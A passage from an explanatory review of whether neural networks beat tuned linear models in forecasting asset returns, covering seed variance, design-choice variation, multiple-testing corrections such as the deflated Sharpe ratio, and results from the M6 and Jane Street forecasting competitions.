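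DLinear's errors support the same conclusion. DLinear can reproduce a persistence forecast exactly, so a well-fitted version should have done about as well as persistence. If it had, ModernTCN would have predicted roughly 9% to 14% of the variance of price changes. That is hard to reconcile with directional accuracy of 50%, so DLinear more likely did worse than persistence.

How the inputs were prepared may explain this. PatchTST rescales each window by its own average and spread, and tuning could turn on such rescaling in ModernTCN. The listed settings for DLinear and the LSTM include no such option. The LSTM failed badly on Bitcoin and the Dow Jones but was only 18% worse than ModernTCN on the euro–dollar rate, which moves within a narrower range. This fits the earlier finding that LSTMs trained on price levels break down when prices leave their training range, a problem that equal numbers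 of tuning trials could not correct.

The reported p-value, below $10^{-15}$, also overstates how certain the ranking is. The test treats the 24 combinations as independent, but they include three US stock indices that move together, and each asset appears twice. All the results come from a single split of each asset's history.

A model can also score well on a simpler target, such as the sign of a return, without having learned much. The master's thesis *Are deep learning models outperforming linear regression model in return prediction?* (van Druten, 2022) used the same ten predictors in linear regression and three tuned networks to predict the sign of S&P 500 returns. On daily data, the regression was right 55.1% of the time and the best network 54.4%. Always predicting "up" would have matched the network. On monthly data, the best network was right 70.9% of the time and the regression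 67.1%, a difference of three months out of 79. Always predicting "up" would have matched the regression. None of the networks was significantly better than the regression.

### How much the seed matters

Saidd reports that the choice of model explains 99.90% of the variation in errors and the random seed only 0.01%. The LSTM's huge errors inflate the 99.90% figure. When errors are put on a common scale within each asset and horizon and the LSTM is left out, the choice of model explains 68.33% and the seed 0.02%.

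The seed figure is misleadingly small because it measures whether one seed number beats another on average across all models, which there is no reason to expect. If seed 123 helps one network and hurts another, the effects cancel in the average and are counted as unexplained variation. A better calculation in the same paper compares runs of the same model on individual assets. In that comparison, differences between seeds account for about 0.1% to 3% of the variation.

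The 3% is small only because some models were much worse than others. Seeds matter more when models perform similarly. In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 study, the average RMSEs of LSTMs with one and two layers differed by 0.35 points, less than the typical variation between seeds. With 30 runs per design, that difference is about 2.5 standard errors, but with three runs it would have been less than one.

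Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging the forecasts from several seeds. If each run's forecast is a common forecast plus independent noise with variance $v$, averaging $m$ runs lowers the expected squared error by

$$v\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right) ,$$

so ten runs remove 90% of the error due to seeds.

Averaging results over random seeds doesn't remove their sensitivity to the network's design. Peng and Wang averaged ten seeds for each network, but with one choice of layer widths, their improved ordinary network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 with four layers, 0.76 with five, 1.20 with six and 0.68 with seven. A researcher who tried all four depths and published only the best would report a ratio more than twice that of the worst.

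### Researchers' choices across 1,056 models

Researchers make many such decisions before they compare any models. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024), in *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, varied seven of them:

- the algorithm
- the target, such as the return above the risk-free rate or above the market
- whether to predict the return itself or a category, such as outperformers
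- how to treat predictors after their publication
- whether to preselect predictors
- whether the training window expands or rolls forward
- which stocks to train on

Chen and colleagues combined the options into 1,056 models. Each model used the same 207 published predictors of US stock returns, and the sample excluded microcaps. They scored each model by the performance of a long–short portfolio of the top and bottom tenths of stocks.

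Across the 1,056 strategies, monthly returns ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% and Sharpe ratios from 0.08 to 1.82. *Better by design* (2024), a summary by Hanauer's employer, the asset manager Robeco, adds that the portfolios weighted stocks by market value and that the figures cover 1987–2021, before costs. Luck alone would not usually produce such a wide range of Sharpe ratios. Over 35 years, the Sharpe ratios of that many equally good, independent strategies would typically differ by about 1.1 from best to worst, compared with the 1.74 observed. These strategies overlap heavily, so luck should have produced an even narrower range.

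Chen and colleagues measured the effect with a "non-standard error", the variation in results when researchers analyse the same data in different reasonable ways. It was 1.59 times the ordinary standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample. If the two are independent and a published model is a random draw from the 1,056, the total uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{1+1.59^2} \approx 1.9$$

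times the reported standard error. A t-statistic would then have to reach about 3.7 to give the confidence that 1.96 normally gives. Real researchers don't choose at random, and some designs are better justified than others, so this is a rough guide.

Non-linear models beat ordinary least squares significantly only when the target was the return above the market, when the models predicted the return itself instead of a category, or when the training window expanded. Gu and colleagues made two of these three choices in their main comparison. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so a penalised regression might have narrowed the advantage further.

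Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal tested 1,152 strategies and also found that design matters. According to their abstract in Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios*, non-standard errors, which measure how much results vary with design choices, often exceeded standard errors. Chen and colleagues report that the ratio of non-standard to standard errors in that study was 1.99 for value-weighted returns before costs.

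### Retuned linear models

Barendse and Cheng come closest to retuning a linear baseline and recalculating a famous result. Gu and colleagues originally found that the best network's monthly R² was 0.13 percentage points higher than the best linear model's, but in the rerun the gap fell to 0.03 points. Better linear models explain only part of the change, because Barendse and Cheng also changed the networks' penalty and extended the test period by five years.

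*What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?* (Esakia and Goltz, 2025) examines how much of the gain remains under realistic trading conditions. According to a summary of the paper, using more company characteristics mattered much more than using more complex models, and the gains from complexity were no longer significant without short positions.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

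Suppose a researcher tests 100 independent trading strategies over five years and none has any skill. Each true Sharpe ratio is zero, but the measured annual ratio varies around zero with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best strategy therefore has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of

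$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.1 .$$

A strategy tested alone needs a ratio of only 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. On average, five of the 100 strategies will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%.

The longer the backtest, the lower the Sharpe ratio that the best of several trials is expected to reach by luck. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) gives an approximate minimum length of $2\ln N/S^2$ years, where $N$ is the number of trials and $S$ is the highest annual Sharpe ratio that the best trial should reach by luck on average. For 100 trials and a ratio of 1, this is about nine years, but the exact calculation for normal returns gives just over six.

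In practice, trials are rarely independent, since a researcher may test 100 versions of the same network. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, estimates the effective number of trials as

$$K_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2} ,$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of trials $i$ and $j$. If the trials are independent, $K_{\mathrm{eff}}$ equals $K$. If they are identical, it equals one.

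The formula can undercount effective trials. For 100 worthless strategies that all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it gives about four. The best of four independent worthless strategies has an expected ratio of 0.46 over five years, but the best of the 100 has an expected ratio of 0.79, the same as the best of about 16 independent ones. Nikolopoulos notes that the measure does not describe the largest result for every pattern of correlations.

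### Clark–West: a simple model inside a larger one

The standard corrections address different problems. Clark and West's 2007 test applies when one model contains the other, as a regression on interest rates contains the historical average. If the extra predictors are worthless, estimating their coefficients raises the larger model's expected squared error. Clark and West's test adjusts for this increase, which the Diebold–Mariano test counts against the larger model.

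Let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the forecasts of the small and large models, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. If the extra predictors are worthless, the larger model's expected squared error is higher by the average of $(\hat y_1-\hat y_2)^2$. Clark and West remove this amount:

$$f_t = e_{1,t}^2-\left[e_{2,t}^2-(\hat y_{1,t}-\hat y_{2,t})^2\right] .$$

They then divide the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and compare the result with the one-sided critical value of about 1.645. The expression for $f_t$ simplifies to $2e_{1,t}(\hat y_{2,t}-\hat y_{1,t})$, so they are testing whether the larger model moves the forecast in the direction that would have corrected the smaller model's error.

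A model can pass the Clark–West test and still forecast worse than a constant forecast of zero. The earlier regression, with 50 predictors, a predictable share of 0.5% and 2,500 days of training data, has an expected R² against zero of −1.5%, yet its expected Clark–West statistic over 4,000 test days is about 2. The predictors contain information, but the regression loses more from estimation error than it gains from them. A significant Clark–West result is evidence of predictability, but someone who wants to use the forecasts still needs the R². Clark and West designed the test for linear regressions, so it is only a rough guide for neural networks.

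### The reality check, Hansen's test and the model confidence set

White's reality check, from 2000, asks whether the best of many models really beats a benchmark. It has four steps:

1. For each model $k$, calculate the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss on every test day, and average the differences to get $\bar d_k$.
2. Record the largest value of $\sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$ across the models, where $n$ is the number of test days.
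3. Build thousands of artificial histories by resampling blocks of days, using the same days for every model. In each history, subtract each model's actual average, so that no model has a true advantage, and record the largest value again.
4. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest value exceeds the actual one.

Resampling the same days for every model preserves their correlations, so 100 near-copies of a network count as little more than one.

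The reality check treats even very poor models as if they were as good as the benchmark, which makes it harder for good models to pass. Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each model's average advantage over the benchmark by its standard error and removes most of the influence of clearly worse models. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* describes Hansen's test as less conservative than the reality check.

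The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason published in 2011, compares models without a benchmark. The procedure first tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest again, until equal accuracy is no longer rejected. At the 95% level, the models that remain include the best one with a probability of at least 95% in large samples. When data are noisy, nearly all the models may remain. If persistence is among them, the test has not shown that any network is better than persistence.

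All three methods need the results of every model tried, including discarded ones. Nikolopoulos argues that in machine learning this record is often impossible to reconstruct, because each choice depends on earlier results. Nikolopoulos proposes running the whole research process, including tuning and selection, on artificial, unpredictable returns. If the process still finds significant profits, something in it is faulty, because it can produce a signal where none exists. Passing the test doesn't show that a strategy works.

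### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio, from 2014, compares a strategy with the best result that luck would be expected to produce. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the benchmark for $N$ trials as

$$SR_0 \approx \sqrt{\mathcal V}\left[0.423\,z_{1-1/N}+0.577\,z_{1-1/(Ne)}\right] ,$$

where $\mathcal V$ is the variance of a Sharpe ratio estimate, $e \approx 2.718$, and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability $q$. The bracket approximates the expected largest of $N$ standard normal draws, about 2.53 for 100 trials. The deflated ratio is

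$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\left(\frac{(\widehat{SR}-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\widehat{SR}+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\widehat{SR}^2}}\right) ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $\widehat{SR}$ is the measured ratio per period, $T$ is the number of returns, and $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ are their skewness and kurtosis. Occasional large losses make skewness negative and kurtosis high, which increases the denominator and so weakens the evidence.

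Researchers usually look for a value above 0.95. In the example with 100 strategies, a measured annual ratio of 1.1 gives a value of about 0.5, and reaching 0.95 takes a ratio of about 1.9. This threshold is stricter than a 5% false-positive rate. If all 100 strategies were independent and worthless, the best would exceed 1.9 in only about one search in 700. A cutoff of about 1.5 would limit such false positives to one search in 20.

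### Applying the corrections to machine-learning strategies

Counting every trial can make a test of trading strategies strict. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded 545 trials and had 139 test days, which put the benchmark at a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of its strategies came close. But most of the trials were scored on other measures, such as prediction losses, so treating them all as independent attempts at a high Sharpe ratio may have made the benchmark too high.

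*Alpha-R1* (2025), which uses a language model to select trading signals, reports deflated Sharpe ratios below 0.95 when it assumes the largest plausible number of trials. It calls this an inherent limit of a one-year test and relies on direct comparisons with other strategies instead. With 50 independent trials and one year of data, a strategy would indeed need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 to reach 0.95. Falling short in such a brief test is therefore inconclusive, but it isn't evidence for the strategy.

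*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports that a transformer-based system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.63 on Chinese shares over 756 days, after about 50 trials. The paper gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.978, above the 0.95 needed to pass, but the standard formula gives about 0.88 with the paper's own inputs. The paper's benchmark Sharpe ratio of 0.93 is also low for 50 independent trials over three years. The formula implies a benchmark of 1.3, which would reduce the deflated ratio to about 0.7.

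Barendse and Cheng tested whether each long–short portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than three passive stock indices. Their corrected test accounts for estimation error in the return forecasts. The table shows the t-statistics for the difference in Sharpe ratio from the S&P 500.

| Model | Ordinary test | Corrected test | Significantly better than all three indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-variable regression | 0.61 | 0.53 | No |
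| Elastic net | 3.59 | 3.86 | Yes |
| Principal components | 3.17 | 3.32 | Yes |
| Partial least squares | 3.87 | 4.07 | Yes |
| Network, one hidden layer | 5.52 | 5.72 | Yes |
| Network, two hidden layers | 2.49 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Network, three hidden layers | 1.17 | 1.34 | No |
| Network, four hidden layers | −2.01 | −0.28 | No |
| Network, five hidden layers | −2.34 | −1.61 | No |

Two of the five networks and three of the four linear models beat all three indices. When Barendse and Cheng instead used the forecasts to time the S&P 500, none of the nine models significantly beat any index.

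Their correction doesn't adjust for the number of strategies. Comparing nine portfolios with three indices takes 27 tests. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, raises the threshold for the test statistic to about 3.1. All five winners still pass on their corrected test. On the ordinary test, which measures what the portfolios earned, the two-layer network fails, leaving one network and three linear models. These tests compare the portfolios with passive indices before costs and don't show whether the networks beat the linear models.

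No one seems to have systematically counted how many published gains from neural networks hold up when all models are tuned equally and the results are corrected for every trial. A few studies chosen for other reasons aren't enough to estimate that share.

### Real gains that strict tests miss

A strategy that fails a strict test may still be good. Suppose a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which many fund managers would be glad to earn, and a researcher has five years of its returns. The table shows how often the strategy would pass each of three tests, and how many years of data it would need for an 80% chance of passing.

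| Test | Required ratio over five years | Chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned strategy, 5% level | 0.74 | 72% | 6 |
| Best of 100, 5% level | 1.47 | 15% | 17 |
| Deflated value above 0.95, 100 trials | 1.87 | 3% | 25 |

An improvement over a good linear model is even harder to detect. Suppose a network truly raises the Sharpe ratio by 0.3 and its returns have a correlation of 0.7 with the linear model's. A single planned comparison would need about 41 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the network were one of 100 independent candidates, the comparison would need about 113 years.

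Researchers can avoid much of this loss by testing fewer models and choosing the main comparison before they look at the test data. They can also allow for correlation between trials, as White's and Hansen's tests do. Nikolopoulos cites Jensen and colleagues, who concluded in 2023 that much research on stock-return predictors holds up when the tests account for this correlation.

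## Competitions scored on future prices

Correcting for repeated trials requires a record of every trial, which researchers rarely keep. A forecasting competition creates that record. Entrants submit forecasts before the outcomes occur, and the organisers then score every entry.

Scoring forecasts on future prices prevents many of the errors found in historical tests. A network can't train on prices that don't exist yet, and nobody can smooth or rescale them. An entrant also can't see a poor score, try ten more seeds and report only the best. Careful researchers avoid these mistakes with historical data too, but readers have to trust that they did. Even careful researchers choose their methods knowing roughly how markets behaved in the test period.

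This protection covers only forecasts submitted during the competition. Huang, Newton and colleagues, in *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6*, tested a method on M6 data after the competition had ended, so their test is an ordinary historical one. Looking only at a competition's winners also reintroduces selection bias.

### How M6 scored forecasts and portfolios

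In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) describe a contest they ran from March 2022 to February 2023 with $300,000 in prizes. It covered 50 stocks from the S&P 500 and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets such as shares or bonds and trade like a single share. The contest had 12 four-week rounds, and teams could use any data.

For each asset, a team gave five probabilities: that the asset's return over the next four weeks would be in the lowest fifth of the 100 returns, the second fifth, and so on up to the highest. The team also submitted a portfolio, which could include short positions.

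The forecasting contest used the *ranked probability score*, or RPS. If $f_k$ is the probability given to fifth $k$, and $q_k$ is 1 for the fifth where the asset ended up and 0 for the others, then

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{j}q_k-\sum_{k=1}^{j}f_k\right)^2 .$$

A perfect forecast scores zero. Because the formula adds up the probabilities from the lowest quintile upward, a forecast that misses by one quintile scores closer to zero than one that misses by four.

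The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. This forecast scores 0.24 for an asset that ends in the highest or lowest fifth, 0.12 for one in the second or fourth, and 0.08 for one in the middle. Each fifth contains 20 assets, so the benchmark averages 0.16 whatever the market does. Overconfidence leads to a worse score, so someone who picked a fifth at random for each asset and gave it a probability of 100% would have an expected score of 0.32.

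The investment contest scored each portfolio by dividing its total return by the standard deviation of its daily returns. Dividing that score by about 15 gives an annual Sharpe ratio, with the risk-free rate set to zero. The benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets.

### Few teams beat equal probabilities

Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark. No team's forecasts improved on the benchmark of equal probabilities by more than 2.5%, and the median forecasting score was 0.162, slightly worse than the benchmark.

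Eleven teams beat both benchmarks, and their forecasts were at most 2.2% better than assigning equal probabilities. Eleven is also the number expected if success in one contest were unrelated to success in the other. Among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04.

Makridakis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 between forecast and portfolio scores among the top fifth of teams by combined rank, and see it as a sign of some link between the two. If they used the raw scores, better portfolios went with worse forecasts within this group, because a lower ranked probability score (RPS) means a better forecast. Choosing teams by combined rank can create this pattern, since a team with poor forecasts gets into the group only if its portfolio did very well.

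Many teams apparently didn't base their portfolios on their forecasts. The organisers classified 42 teams' portfolios as disconnected from their forecasts, and another 16 as tending to bet against them. They argue that good forecasts would have been more valuable if teams had managed risk better. When they rebuilt the portfolios of the ten best forecasters with a risk model, the average ratio of return to risk rose from 0.23 to 0.87. But they chose those ten teams after seeing the results, and the median ratio rose only from 0.37 to 0.50.

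The average of all 138 teams' forecasts beat equal probabilities. Averaging moderates extreme forecasts, and even the 38 successful teams were overconfident. Outcomes to which they gave a probability above 30% happened less often than they predicted.

### Predicting volatility instead of direction

A team could beat the forecasting benchmark without knowing which assets would rise. In *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting*, de Vilmarest and Werge (2023) counted how often each type of asset ended up in each fifth of the return ranking between 2015 and 2020.

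| Type of asset | Best fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 28.7% | 18.1% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Share funds | 10.9% | 24.2% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 13.1% |
| Bond funds | 9.5% | 15.1% | 23.2% | 34.6% | 17.6% |

Single stocks are more volatile than diversified funds, so they end up at the extremes more often. Forecasts from a fixed table of each asset's past frequencies had an RPS of 0.1570 over the last nine months of 2021, 1.9% better than equal probabilities. That improvement is most of the best margin in the competition, though it was measured over a different period.

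De Vilmarest and Werge entered a GARCH-type volatility model that updates its coefficients with every new return. They assumed that assets of the same type had the same expected return. They came fifth in the forecasting contest but 42nd in the investment contest.

Filip Staněk won the combined contest with a neural network. Institute For the Future's *M6 Conference* lists Staněk's prizes as first place overall and fourth in forecasting. Staněk also came sixth in the investment contest, one place short of a prize.

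Staněk (2024), in *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios*, describes a feed-forward network with two hidden layers. It turns 81 inputs, such as past returns, volatility and technical indicators, into the five probabilities. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates some of the first one's weights. Each asset $m$ has a single learned number $\theta_m$, and the weights $\beta_m$ of the final layer are

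$$\beta_m = a + b\,\theta_m ,$$

where all assets share $a$ and $b$. All other weights are the same for every asset. The design is a compromise between one model for all assets, which ignores their differences, and a separate model for each, which would have too little data. It also let Staněk train on 900 extra stocks and funds. Most of the improvement over naive forecasts came from training on all the assets together, and the asset-specific numbers played a smaller part.

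The network's RPS was 0.15689, also 1.9% better than equal probabilities. Staněk attributes its good performance entirely to predicting volatility. When the network raised an asset's probability of ending in the best fifth, it usually raised the probability of the worst fifth too, which gives an investor no reason to buy or sell. Staněk tried several ways of turning the forecasts into portfolios before the contest, and none passed a backtest.

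Other leading entries used very different methods. *Adaptive forecasting in dynamic markets* (Catlin, 2025) describes the entry that won the investment contest. It used AutoTS, a program that searches a large collection of forecasting models and repeatedly modifies and recombines the best settings. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (Vilar, 2025) describes the entry that came fifth overall, with forecasts close to the averages for each category of asset.

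### Why M6 can't compare networks with simple models

Makridakis and colleagues asked teams only for brief descriptions of their methods, because they feared that experts wouldn't enter if they had to reveal more. They sorted the descriptions into broad types. Among the top 20% of forecasters, 14 teams used machine learning, 12 used time-series methods, 3 relied at least partly on judgment, and 5 gave too little detail to classify. In the investment contest, time-series methods outnumbered machine learning 14 to 10.

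These counts don't show which type works better. The machine-learning group doesn't separate neural networks from tree ensembles, and it includes combinations with time-series models. The organisers don't say how many teams of each type entered. If twice as many teams used machine learning as time-series methods, a count of 14 to 12 would be a poor result for machine learning.

Teams also differed in their inputs and effort. Only 26 of the 163 teams sent a new entry in every round. Another 39 sent one entry at the start, and the organisers reused it all year. A weak result could therefore reflect an outdated forecast rather than a bad model.

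### Jane Street's competition

In a later competition, the trading firm Jane Street tested entrants' models on market data that arrived after submissions closed. According to *Research note · trading-models desk*, neural networks won both this competition and an earlier Jane Street one, even though tree ensembles remain the usual choice for tabular data. One entrant, E. Volkova, used a GRU, a simpler variant of the LSTM, to process each day's data in sequence, and trained it to predict four related quantities as well as the main target.

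Volkova also updated the model with each new day's data. In tests on past data, this raised the score by 0.008, compared with 0.0007 from combining several models. A linear model can be updated daily too, so this gain is not specific to networks.

The wins are better evidence for networks than M6 is, because the entrants competed on a common prediction task. But the wins don't show how much better a network is than a well-tuned linear model, or whether its forecasts would make money after costs.

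### How much luck one year allows

In M6's forecasting contest, three of the 163 teams beat a forecast of equal probabilities in all 12 rounds. If each round were a coin flip, the expected number of such teams would be 0.04. The three teams almost certainly had some skill, although it may have been no more than knowing which assets were volatile.

The investment results look much more like luck. Four teams beat the benchmark in at least nine rounds, three of them in exactly nine and one in 11. If each round had been a coin flip, about 11 of the 148 teams that didn't simply copy the benchmark would have reached nine or more.

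In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) simulated 163 teams with randomly chosen portfolios and scored them on the actual returns. The 99th-percentile score averaged 29.8 across the simulations, equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0. In the real contest it was 26.2, or about 1.7. The results agree partly because Staněk set the simulated mix of long and short positions to match the real results.

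Staněk also tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. The standard test is unusable with so many teams and so little data. In simulations with 163 equally skilled teams, it wrongly found differences every time. Staněk recalibrated the test by randomly reversing teams' portfolios. This gave a p-value of 0.926, so the results are compatible with equal skill.

The test could easily miss a few good investors, so its result doesn't prove that no team had skill. If the teams' returns were independent, one team with a true Sharpe ratio 2 higher than everyone else's would raise the test statistic by about 4 on average, while luck alone typically moves it by 18. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) adjusted the teams' returns for standard market patterns and found that most had not outperformed significantly.

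The prizes also encouraged teams to gamble. A team far down the table gains little from a safe portfolio, because it needs to overtake the leaders. Staněk started with long positions in all 100 assets, then shorted them all in the eighth round after slipping down the combined table. The benchmark fell 7.3% in that round, its worst of the year. Staněk went back to long positions in every asset for the next round, when the benchmark rose 11%.

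Staněk calls the timing a coincidence and attributes the final rank mostly to chance. In simulations, adjusting positions based on the current ranking roughly tripled the chance of winning the investment contest, even though this strategy lost money on average. The winning strategy in such a contest may therefore be a bad one for investors to copy.

Even without such tactics, first place is weak evidence of skill. The best of many entries with no skill usually scores well, and a Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. A team with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would win only about 6% of the time against 162 independent teams with no skill. If one team in 100 were that good, the winner would be one of them in only about one contest in eleven.

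Makridakis and colleagues suggest a contest of two to five years would be better, but they doubt teams would stay involved. Five years could be enough to identify an exceptional investor, but not to detect the modest advantage a network might have over a good linear model.
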